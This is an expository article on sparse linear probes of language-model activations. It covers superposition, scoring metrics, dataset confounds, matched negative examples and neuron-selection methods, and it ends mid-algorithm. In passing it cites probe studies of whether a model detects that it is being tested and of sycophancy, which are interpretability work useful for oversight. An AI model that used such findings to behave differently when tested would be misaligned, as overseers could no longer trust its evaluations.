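# Sparse Linear Probes on Language Model Activations: Found Concepts or Overfitted Data

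## What a sparse probe is and what a high score could mean

A sparse linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is in French, from a handful of the numbers that a language model computes while processing it. Researchers use such probes to find out whether a model holds a piece of information and where. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method under the name "sparse probing" and applied it to more than 100 properties. When a probe that uses one number out of thousands classifies nearly every example correctly, that number may be the model's representation of the property. The same score can also occur because a search through so many numbers found one that fits the examples by chance, or because the examples are flawed.

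### The numbers a probe uses

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. An activation is any number computed inside the model while it processes a token.

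Inside the MLP, a matrix first expands the residual-stream vector into a longer one. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each entry separately, and a second matrix returns the result to the original length. Here, as in Gurnee and colleagues' work, a "neuron" is one entry of the longer vector just after the nonlinear function, though some authors use the word for any coordinate of any vector in the network. Gurnee and colleagues' smallest model has 12,288 neurons in six layers, and their largest has 524,288 in 32 layers, or 16,384 per layer.

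Let the vector a hold the activations of all the neurons in one layer. A linear probe on that layer computes

predicted probability = sigmoid(w·a + b)

where w contains one weight per neuron, w·a is the sum of the activations after multiplication by their weights, and b is a single number that shifts the total. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any total z to a value between 0 and 1. The probe is k-sparse if at most k entries of w differ from zero. With k = 1 it amounts to a threshold on one neuron: for a weight of 2 and a b of −3, the predicted probability passes one half exactly when the activation exceeds 1.5. For a property of a single token, a comes from that token. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations over the passage.

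Once the k neurons are chosen, fitting w and b is ordinary logistic regression. Choosing the neurons is harder, since a layer of 16,384 neurons contains about 134 million possible pairs. Statisticians call this step feature selection and have several competing procedures for it. Instead of neurons, sparse probes often use the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that converts activations into longer vectors whose entries are mostly zero.

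### Why look for single neurons at all

Restricting a probe to a few coordinates makes sense only if individual coordinates mean something, and there is little reason to expect this of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument for word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. If we multiply all the vectors by a random invertible matrix M, and the weights that act on them by the inverse of M, the two changes cancel and the model's outputs stay the same. But every coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones, so information that was in one coordinate is spread over all of them. Nothing in the architecture favours the original coordinates over the mixed ones.

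The trick fails inside the MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so mixing the entries beforehand changes the result. Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis. They add that a privileged basis makes it worth asking whether properties line up with neurons, but does not guarantee that they do.

Later evidence favours neurons over other coordinates, up to a point. Gurnee and colleagues compared the most predictive neurons in a layer with the most predictive coordinates after randomly mixing the same activations, and the neurons predicted better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of components that preserves subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates of the MLP's output, where no nonlinearity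 singles out the axes. But Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same model for small groups of neurons that recur across prompts, and groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of held-out prompts. The search method may explain some of the shortfall. Still, a sparse probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing, because the information may be present in a form that no small set of neurons captures.

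One reason for such failures is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that a person would recognise, not an input to a classifier. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active, but it could store more, with some interference, when each was rarely active.

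Superposition can fit five features into two dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If only feature 1 is present, the activation vector points along direction 1. Its component is 1 along that direction, 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along each of the other two. If we subtract 0.31 from each component and set negative values to zero, only feature 1 stays above zero. This fails when both neighbouring features are present but feature 1 is not. Their components along direction 1 add up to 0.62, so subtracting 0.31 leaves a false signal for feature 1. Superposition therefore works better when features seldom occur together.

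Suppose a neuron lies along direction 1. It responds to feature 1, and more weakly to features 2 and 5. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. A researcher who tested this neuron only on examples of features 2, 3 and 4 would find that it picks out feature 2 perfectly, and would not learn that it responds three times as strongly to feature 1 as to feature 2.

Superposition is still a hypothesis in large models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. For probing, the cause matters less than the fact that polysemantic neurons are common and that a probe's score on a narrow dataset can hide them.

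### How to score a probe

A probe's score on its training data is little evidence of how well it will do on new examples, because its weights were fitted to the training data. Researchers therefore hold out some labelled examples as test data and score the probe on those. When they also need to choose between several probes or settings, careful researchers use a third set, the validation data, so that the test data doesn't influence the choice.

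The choice of measure matters too. Take a test set of 1,000 passages, 100 of them French, and a probe that flags 120 passages, 90 of them correctly. It has 90 true positives (TP), 30 false positives (FP) and 10 false negatives (FN). Then:

- Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of flagged passages that really are French: 90/120, or 0.75.
- Recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of French passages that the probe flags: 90/100, or 0.90.
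- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), here 0.82.

Plain accuracy would be 96%, but a classifier that never flags anything would get 90%. This is why Gurnee and colleagues rely mainly on F1. They also look at precision and recall separately. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or tracks something broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that it tracks something narrower, such as French nouns.

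F1 can mislead because its baseline depends on how common the positive examples are. A classifier that labels every example positive scores 0.67 when half the examples are positive and 0.20 when 11% are. Both proportions occur in the datasets of Gurnee and colleagues, so an F1 of 0.7 is barely above the baseline for some of their properties and well above it for others.

The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, explain it as the likelihood that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the share of positives. AUROC is calculated without choosing a cut-off between yes and no, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a particular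 cut-off would produce.

### The case for sparse probes

Gurnee and colleagues ran their probes on seven models from the Pythia suite, which EleutherAI built for studies of this kind. The models range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes tested for ten collections of properties. Some concern single tokens, such as part of speech or capitalisation. Others concern whole passages, such as the language of parliamentary proceedings or the programming language of source files, or facts about named people, such as occupation. For every combination of model, property, layer and selection method, they trained probes at a range of values of k, the number of neurons a probe can use, and recorded the score on held-out data. If performance barely drops as k falls from 256 to 1, a single neuron carries nearly all the predictive information that the larger probe could use.

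A probe with thousands of free weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, so its success may reflect the probe more than the model. Gurnee and colleagues' central claim is that a probe with very few weights lacks the capacity to memorise patterns that merely correlate with the property, so its success is a more reliable signal that the model explicitly represents the property and uses it in later computation.

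Having few weights limits how much a sparse probe can memorise, but the weight count leaves out the search that picked the neurons. Sparsity also doesn't rule out correlated patterns, because if some correlate of the label has its own neuron, a one-neuron probe can exploit it as easily as it could the intended concept. The number of weights in a probe also has no bearing on whether later layers of the model use the neuron.

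Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a probe reveals little about cause and effect, that its results can shift with details of the set-up or with errors and spurious correlations in the dataset, and that strong conclusions need further analysis of the neurons found. They note that their natural-language dataset consists of parliamentary proceedings that are similar in style and subject, so a probe for a language could be detecting a style or a topic instead. They describe sparsity as a way to make a probe's result easier to follow up.

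### Six explanations of a high score

If a one-neuron probe reaches an F1 of 0.95 on held-out data, the score supports a detection claim, that the neuron's activation predicts the label in data of this kind. People usually want to make a localisation claim, that this neuron is where the model represents the concept. That requires ruling out several less interesting explanations for the score.

The simplest kind of overfitting is sampling overfit, a fit to chance patterns in the training examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained dense probes on an image classifier for 148 visual concepts, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without for each probe. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on held-out images was 81%, where guessing would give 50%. Testing on fresh examples from the same source is enough to expose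 this kind of error, and using fewer weights should reduce it.

The second explanation for a high score, selection of the best of many neurons, still applies when a probe has few weights. Suppose all 524,288 neurons in the largest Pythia model fired at random, like coin tosses, on 20 labelled examples. On average, one of them would match the labels perfectly or reverse them perfectly, and a probe could use either, since weights can be negative. Real neurons are neither independent nor simply on or off, so this figure is only a rough indication, but it shows how a classifier with a single weight can overfit. With hundreds of examples, a perfect accidental match is extremely unlikely, but chance can still inflate the score somewhat. Selecting neurons on one set of examples and scoring them on another corrects for this. Repeating the entire search with random labels shows how high a score luck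 alone can produce. Choosing which results to report can also inflate scores. Kantamneni and colleagues warn against trying many probes and keeping the one with the best test score. Gurnee and colleagues, in their comparison of model sizes, report the highest held-out F1 over all layers. This inflates the score, though probably only slightly, since there are at most 32 layers.

A dataset artefact, a property that goes with the label in the dataset at hand without being the concept, is harder to detect because the held-out examples in an ordinary test share it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues created such a case deliberately. For horses, for example, they trained a probe, collected images without horses that it wrongly flagged, and used those images as the positive examples for a second probe, whose training data contained no horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes of this second kind still averaged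 74% at recognising the real concept, compared with 81% for the standard ones. Because the first probe was trained on the concept, the images it wrongly flagged may genuinely resemble the concept in some ways. The exact figures may not apply to neurons in language models, but the weakness of the held-out test does. To guard against artefacts, a researcher needs negative examples that share everything with the positives except the concept, a check of what else activates the neuron in ordinary text, and test data gathered in a different way.

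Even with a sound label and a fair dataset, a probe can score well because the answer was already in the input words. Whether a token contains a digit, for instance, depends on the token alone, and Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe could predict each of their plain-text properties by sorting the vocabulary into two groups. A probe for part of speech can also do well by recognising common nouns one by one. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard response, the control task, which assigns a random label to each word type. A probe that also scores well on the random labels can memorise words. Running the same procedure on a network with randomised weights gives a second baseline, because that network has learned nothing about language but still passes on information about its input.

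In the two remaining possibilities, the model does represent the concept. In one, nothing later in the model depends on it. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing, which a probe can decode even though no later step uses it. Gurnee and colleagues found something like this when they removed individual neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. The model's ability to answer questions about those facts hardly changed. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the neurons merely responded to a fact computed earlier or whether other neurons compensated for their removal.

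In the other case, the model represents the concept and uses it. Establishing this requires intervention, which means changing the activations and observing the output. Shilov and colleagues provide a good example, using six neurons they found by a method other than probing. Setting these neurons to zero disrupted most of the model's predictions after "an", where the next word should begin with a vowel sound, while setting six random neurons to zero left most predictions nearly unchanged.

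Even if intervening on the chosen neurons succeeds, other neurons could still be candidates. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that L1 regularisation, a common way of forcing weights to zero, is known to pick one of several correlated inputs more or less arbitrarily. Two runs on slightly different samples could then select different neurons and get the same score. The localisation claim therefore also depends on whether the same neurons are selected when the training sample changes.

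## Building a dataset that separates the concept from its correlates

A probe only has to separate the positive examples from the negative ones, so it can use any difference between them, such as topic or length. The negative examples therefore largely determine what a score can show.

### What the negatives rule out

Suppose a researcher wants to find a neuron for politicians and collects passages that mention them by name as positive examples. Gurnee and colleagues use this example, is_politician, to show that each obvious choice of negative examples fails to rule out another explanation. If the negatives are the names of other people, a neuron that responds to all political content would score as well as a neuron for politicians, because the dataset contains no other political terms, such as "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person's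 name would do well, because few random tokens are names.

The natural remedy is to include both other people's names and political text that names nobody among the negatives. There must be enough of these difficult negatives to affect the score, or the researcher must score them separately. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 politicians' names and 1,000 negatives, of which 950 are random tokens and 50 are other people's names. A neuron that fires on every name and nothing else produces 50 false positives and an F1 of 0.98. If 500 of the negatives are names, its F1 falls to 0.80. Even with enough difficult negatives, a neuron can score well on a balanced sample and still fire mostly on something else in ordinary text.

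### Choices in the sparse-probing datasets

Gurnee and colleagues took the most care with negatives in their compound-word dataset. They wanted neurons that respond to "social security" as a unit and not to either word alone. For each of 21 compounds, they collected 2,000 short sequences that end in the compound, 4,000 that end in the first word and a different second word (such as "social media"), and 4,000 that end in a different first word and the same second word (such as "national security"). The probe used the activations at the last token. A neuron that only detects "security" would fire on all the positives and on 4,000 negatives, for an F1 of 0.5. If the negatives had been random word pairs, the same neuron would have scored close to 1.

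Many single neurons distinguished the compound from the negative examples almost perfectly. But all the negatives shared a word with the compound, so the test did not measure how these neurons responded to other phrases. In a wider range of text, they also fired on many unrelated phrases.

Some of the other datasets followed the same reasoning. For verb tense, the negatives were all verbs. For the numerators of fractions in LaTeX, a typesetting language, half the negatives were denominators and half were random tokens.

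A probe trained on facts about people might learn a few famous names instead of the property. Gurnee and colleagues let each name occur at most three times in a dataset. They also used only the activations at surname tokens, because first names correlate with gender and other properties. Using surnames only reduces this second problem, since attention can carry information from the first name to the surname. The cap also doesn't stop the same person from appearing in both training and test data. Preventing that would require splitting the data by name.

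Gurnee and colleagues' athlete dataset shows that negatives from the same category can fail to separate a concept from its correlates. Each probe had to distinguish the players of one sport from the players of four others, and the search found neurons that seemed to represent particular kinds of athlete. When Gurnee and colleagues checked which tokens activated these neurons most on average, they found that most of the neurons represented a sport in general rather than its players, and that the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

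Properties of whole passages raise a further difficulty, because nobody knows in advance which tokens will activate the relevant neuron. Averaging activations over the passage avoids having to choose tokens, but it loses the information about which ones activated the neuron. If one neuron has an activation of 0.2 on every French token, and another has an activation of 1 on French nouns and 0 elsewhere, both average 0.2 in a passage where a fifth of the tokens are nouns, so a probe on the averages can't distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the activations of their language neurons token by token afterwards. Averaging also includes text that lacks the property, such as the licence at the top of a source file, so they skipped the first 50 tokens of each file. Accuracy was still lowest for HTML and XML, which often contain a lot of ordinary prose.

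Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the parliamentary texts in their language dataset share a style and topics. This similarity helps in one respect, because a neuron for parliamentary debate in general would fire on all nine languages and so couldn't separate French from the rest. But the dataset contains no French recipes or novels, so a neuron that responds only to French parliamentary speech would score as well as a neuron for French. The topics also aren't identical, since French speakers presumably mention France more often. They took a random stretch of each document, partly to avoid openings that reveal the speaker's country.

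### Matched pairs

A researcher can write a negative for each positive, ideally changing only the concept, instead of collecting several kinds of negatives. This is meant to prevent label leakage, where something other than the concept reveals the label.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built datasets of this kind for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They use "delineation" to mean deciding what falls under a concept and producing examples with and without it. They drafted a definition, had a language model write examples without seeing the definition, and labelled those examples using the draft and their own intuition. When they noticed that their labels relied on something missing from the definition, they added it. After two or three rounds, they had defined ambition as wanting to achieve a goal, a result or a higher status through one's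 own effort, skill or courage.

Abdelwahab and colleagues used 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, as templates for the pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote one text with the concept and one without, both imitating the sentence structure of the same template. In one ambition pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. Because the templates have nothing to do with the concept, sentence structure shouldn't reveal the label. They also discarded pairs that contained giveaway words such as "ambitious" or "aspire".

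GPT-4o doesn't always write what a prompt requests, so they used it with a different prompt to label every text, and kept only pairs whose members received opposite labels. To check its labels, four people labelled 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75 for both concepts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 98% of the ambition examples and 93% of the envy examples. These figures are somewhat inflated because they exclude 37 ambition examples and 29 envy examples on which the human labels were doubtful. For investigation and democracy, one person labelled the examples, and GPT-4o matched 92% of those labels.

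Abdelwahab and colleagues trained dense probes on the residual stream, so their study doesn't test single neurons, though the datasets would suit a sparse probe equally well. In layers 15 and 32 of Llama 3 8B, probes on the last token reached between 90% and 96% accuracy, depending on the concept. But a probe for ambition still reached 87% when trained on the average of a text's token embeddings, taken before any layer had processed them, which contains no information about word order or context. The templates matched sentence structure but not vocabulary, and words like "aim" and "reach" appear more often in the texts about ambitious characters. Chance is 50%, so the words alone could account for most of the ambition probe's above-chance accuracy at 91% or 92%.

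Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that longer texts show the model doing more than this. In stories of 32 sentences, of which only two expressed the concept, the last-token probe's output rose on those two sentences and fell afterwards, whereas the output of a probe on the running average of all tokens did not follow them. The comparison slightly disadvantages the running-average probe, because averaging dilutes the two sentences among thirty others. A word-based classifier applied to one sentence at a time would be a better baseline. They also acknowledge that the same model wrote the training and test examples, that they checked only a sample of pairs against the templates, and that subtler patterns may still leak the label.

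Editing the positive example to create the negative gives a closer match. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) does this for seven of its 17 concepts, including hedging and negation, using rules to remove or replace the relevant words in a passage while keeping the topic and most of the vocabulary. The negatives for the other ten concepts come from unrelated sources. Probes scored above 0.90 AUROC on six concepts, all with unrelated negatives, whichever way Agarwal combined the token activations. The five concepts that stayed near chance all had edited negatives. This contrast probably overstates the effect of the negatives, because concepts such as hedging depend on a few words in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. Still, these scores don't show that models represent an academic tone better than they represent hedging.

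Matched pairs can also distort a probe's accuracy if the researcher splits them between the training and test data. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset that contains two versions of each example, one with a conflict between sources of information and one without. A random split put one version in the training data and the other in the test data, so the test example was almost a copy of a training example with the opposite label. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised it to 56%. Near-copies with the same label would have inflated the accuracy instead.

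### Do accurate probes match their concepts?

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to measure how well a probe captures its intended concept, which they call concept alignment. They studied ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier. For each concept, they compared the standard probe's weight direction with that of the probe trained on its false positives. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets. They take this as a sign that standard probes rely heavily on correlates. However, some of the similarity comes from the method itself, because the second probe's positive examples were ones the standard probe had classified as positive, and both probes used the same negatives.

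They also proposed three measures of alignment. One is hard accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy after the background of each test image is replaced with a random image that lacks the concept. For standard probes, accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely above chance. Such a large drop suggests that the probes depended heavily on the background, although pasted backgrounds look unnatural and may disturb the network in other ways.

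The segmentation score is the share of positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline. It was 16% for standard probes and 23% for probes trained to match the outlines. It's hard to say how bad 16% is without knowing how much of the image the objects fill.

The third measure, augmentation robustness, concerns changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image or removing its colour. If v is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and Δz is the resulting change in the activations, then

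robustness = 1 − |v·Δz|/‖Δz‖, averaged over images.

A value of 1 means that the change has no effect on the probe's output. Standard probes scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but an arbitrary probe would also score close to 1, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing probes than for validating a single probe.

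The probe trained on outlines had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the five basic types, at 63%, but the highest hard accuracy, at 59%. Anyone choosing a probe by ordinary accuracy would have rejected the one that depended least on the background.

### A procedure for checking a dataset

Before fitting any probe, a researcher can list the properties that might correlate with the label. For passages, these usually include length, topic, source, format, and whether a person or a machine wrote the text. For single tokens, *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes for categories of words, compares each category with random tokens matched on properties such as frequency, length, capitalisation, and whether the token begins with a space.

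The next step is to make each correlate equally common among positives and negatives, or to vary it independently of the concept. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did both. Earlier studies had trained probes to detect whether a model was being tested, using benchmark questions as positives and ordinary user requests as negatives. The benchmark questions were longer (a median of 248 characters against 113), so Devbunova sampled user requests with a matching distribution of lengths. The benchmark questions also had a distinctive format, such as multiple choice. Devbunova separated format from purpose by adding user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts from a test dataset.

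A probe trained in the usual way on Llama 3.1 8B classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the ordinary requests. But it also classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, and none of the conversational test prompts, because it had learned the format. When Devbunova trained a probe on all four groups, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2% and the probe recognised every conversational test prompt. This doesn't prove that the new probe detects testing. A language model had rewritten the requests, and the conversational test prompts all came from one dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognise these sources instead.

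Balancing a correlate across labels keeps it from predicting the label by itself, but if every example has the same format, the score doesn't show whether the probe works in other formats. Varying the format tests this but requires more data.

The last step is to try to predict the label without the model. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) did this with six crude features of an answer, including its length, number of negations and share of hedging words. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs true answers with common falsehoods, these features identified the true answers with an AUROC of 0.715. On HaluEval QA, the AUROC was 0.973, largely because the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. On such data, a neuron that tracks answer length could be mistaken for a hallucination neuron.

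Namjoo and colleagues also repair the dataset by repeatedly removing the pair whose two answers differ most in the direction that the crude classifier exploits, then refitting the classifier, until it does little better than chance. This left 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs, on which the classifier had an AUROC of 0.528. The repair covers only the features on the list, and it may remove some legitimate signal, since the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial.

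A broader test trains a classifier on all the words, usually with TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives more weight to those that occur in few texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both this kind of classifier and always guessing the most common label. TF-IDF can score far above chance. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), it reached 54.6% accuracy on ten emotions, where chance is 10%, and the probe reached 63.6%. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that TF-IDF came within 0.03 AUROC of the probes for sycophancy, or flattering agreement, on one model and within 0.08 on another.

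A probe is also worth comparing with a classifier given only facts about how the dataset was built. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) predicts the outcome when a model receives conflicting instructions. Its best probe scored 0.97, but a classifier given only the type of instruction and a few other details of the setup scored 0.80.

A strong word baseline doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because the model also gets its evidence from the words. TF-IDF may use thousands of weights, so if a sparse probe matches its performance with a single neuron, that neuron combines evidence from many words into one number. It remains unclear whether that number represents the concept or only a list of associated words.

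Examples with misleading wording can help show whether a probe detects a concept or only the words that usually accompany it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes a test that used 220 requests written with misleading surface cues and probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities each request called for. The probes were right 79% of the time on the property that the cues were meant to disguise, compared with about 62% for text-based classifiers.

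## Choosing the few dimensions and fitting the probe

After building the dataset, a researcher has to choose the k neurons the probe may use. Ideally, they would fit a probe to every set of k neurons and keep the best, but a layer of 16,384 neurons contains more than 10^29 sets of eight.

Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, write the problem as

minimise Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w·aᵢ + b), with at most k non-zero entries in w

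where aᵢ holds the activations for example i, yᵢ is its label, and the loss is large when the probe gets the label wrong. The limit on non-zero entries makes the problem NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Particular instances can still be easy. Most researchers settle for a shortcut, and the usual one is to score the neurons and take the k with the highest scores.

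### Why the best neurons may not make the best set

A small example shows what can go wrong. The activations below are invented.

| Example | Has the property? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B | yes | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | yes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| D | no | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| E | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | no | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With a suitable threshold, neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone classifies five of the six examples correctly and misses only C. Neuron 3 classifies at most four correctly. Neuron 4 takes the same values on both classes, so it gets three right, which is no better than guessing.

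Neurons 1 and 2 are both inactive on C, D, E and F, so a probe using only those two cannot separate C from the other three. Neuron 3 minus neuron 4 equals 1 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one, so a probe with weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5 classifies all six correctly. No other pair of neurons can do this. Neuron 4 carries no information about the property by itself, but it tracks something else that also drives neuron 3, and subtracting it leaves only the part of neuron 3 that depends on the property.

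### Scoring neurons one at a time

The simplest score is the difference of class means. For neuron j,

score = |mean activation on positive examples − mean activation on negative examples|.

In the example, the four neurons score 4, 2, 1 and 0, so a researcher with k = 2 would choose neurons 1 and 2.

This score depends on scale. Neuron 2's activations are half the size of neuron 1's and carry the same information, but neuron 2 scores half as much. Some recent studies rescale the activations before comparing the classes. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) divides each unit's activations by the mean size of its non-zero activations. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) converts activations to z-scores, the number of standard deviations each value lies from the mean.

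The F-statistic builds the correction into the score. It compares the variation between the two classes with the variation inside them:

F = between-class sum of squares / (within-class sum of squares/(n − 2))

for n examples in two classes. Neurons 1 and 2 now tie at 4, while neuron 3 scores 0.375 and neuron 4 scores 0.

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A label that is positive half the time has one bit of uncertainty. When neuron 1 is active, the label is always positive, so no uncertainty remains. When it is silent, which happens on four examples, one in four is positive and 0.81 bits remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.54 bits, so neuron 1 reduces uncertainty by 0.46 bits. Unlike the other two scores, mutual information can also detect a neuron that takes middling values on positive examples and extreme values on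 negative ones, although a linear probe could not make much use of such a neuron.

Estimating mutual information is harder. Neuron 3's six values are all different, so an estimate that treated each value as its own category would give neuron 3 one bit, the maximum. Gurnee and colleagues use an estimator for continuous data that relies on each activation's nearest neighbours.

All three methods are blind to combinations. Neuron 4 is useless alone, so none of them would choose it.

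### Using the weights of a larger probe

Another approach is to fit a probe on all the neurons and see which ones it relies on. The usual choice is L1-penalised logistic regression, often called the Lasso, which minimises

Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w·aᵢ + b) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The second term adds a penalty of λ for each unit of weight. A neuron's weight stays at exactly zero unless it can reduce the loss by at least λ per unit. The researcher ranks the neurons by |wⱼ| and takes the top k.

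This method fits the weights together, so it can find combinations of neurons. In the example, a strong penalty leaves only neuron 1 with a non-zero weight, but a weak enough penalty puts the largest weights on neurons 3 and 4.

Ranking neurons by weight can mislead, because a weight can be large or small for reasons unrelated to the information in the neuron. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) raises the concern that such rankings are sensitive to correlations between dimensions, to their variance and to the strength of the penalty. Correlated neurons can also swap places in the ranking when the training sample changes. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* tries to reduce this dependence by fitting several regressions and ranking each SAE latent by its median position across them.

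The Lasso also tends to keep too many inputs. Bertsimas and colleagues generated data in which exactly 30 of 1,000 inputs mattered. As the number of examples grew, the Lasso found all 30 but kept including irrelevant ones. The researchers also compared methods on gene data with 14,858 inputs, about the number of neurons in a layer of the largest Pythia model. To distinguish two types of lung cancer, the Lasso used 171 genes and reached an AUROC of 0.987, while their exact method used 50 genes and reached 0.982.

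Before sparse probing was applied to language models, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used probe weights to rank the dimensions of a model's hidden vectors, which they call neurons. They studied translation and language models built from recurrent networks, an older architecture than the transformer. Their probe used an elastic-net penalty, which adds a squared-weight term, λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ², to the L1 penalty. The L1 term removes unhelpful dimensions, and the squared term spreads weight over a group of correlated dimensions instead of picking one of them.

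Their tasks had many labels, such as all the parts of speech, so they had to merge the labels' rankings into one list. For each label, they took the dimensions with the largest weights that together made up a small percentage of the total. They then raised the percentage step by step, adding the new dimensions to the end of the list each time.

Gurnee and colleagues' adaptive thresholding also uses an elastic net, but fits it repeatedly. It fits a probe on a large set of neurons, keeps the k neurons with the largest absolute weights, and fits a new probe on those, then repeats this over a schedule of decreasing k. Each refit can adjust the remaining neurons' weights to compensate for the neurons just removed, so the ranking at k = 8 doesn't depend on weights from a probe that had a thousand neurons available. A single run also produces probes for many values of k.

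### Searching over sets

Greedy search picks the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the probe when combined with those already chosen. In the example, it would start with neuron 1 or 2 and so miss the best pair, though it would find a perfect set of three.

Greedy search is expensive if every candidate set needs its own probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wanted to select 50 of the 768 dimensions in the word vectors of BERT, an early transformer from Google. That would take around 38,000 probes for each grammatical property. Their solution was a probe that needs fitting only once. For each value of a property, such as past or present tense, it models the word vectors as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution described by a mean for each dimension and a covariance for each pair. To get the model for any subset of dimensions, one deletes the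 means and covariances of the others. Bayes' rule then turns the Gaussians into a probability for each value:

p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σᵤ p(h | u) p(u)

where h is the word vector restricted to the chosen dimensions, v is the value in question, and the sum runs over all values u.

They fitted the Gaussians on training data, chose dimensions by how well the probe predicted validation data, and reported results on separate test data. Across 36 languages, about 35 dimensions were enough to capture most of what the probe could extract from BERT about a property such as gender or tense.

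This probe's boundary between two values can curve, so the probe isn't linear. It also depends on the activations being roughly Gaussian. When they aren't, a useful dimension can look useless, and adding dimensions can make the probe's predictions worse. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also avoids training a separate probe for each combination of dimensions, but does so by training one set of probe parameters to work with any combination.

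### Finding the best set with a proof

In optimal sparse probing, Gurnee and colleagues use the method of Bertsimas and colleagues to find the best set of dimensions and prove that no other set is better. The classifier is a support vector machine with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·a + b)), where the label y is 1 or −1. An example adds nothing to this loss once the classifier gets it right by a sufficient margin. The training objective also includes a penalty on the squared weights, controlled by a constant γ.

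Let s be a list of zeros and ones that marks which neurons are in the set, and let c(s) be the lowest cost that any classifier restricted to those neurons can reach. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that c remains well defined and convex, or bowl-shaped, when the entries of s can be fractions. A flat surface that touches a bowl at one point lies on or below it everywhere else. Fitting a classifier to one set therefore also gives a lower limit on the cost of every other set. The algorithm has four steps:

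1. Start with some set, such as the one the Lasso picks, and fit the classifier to get its cost.
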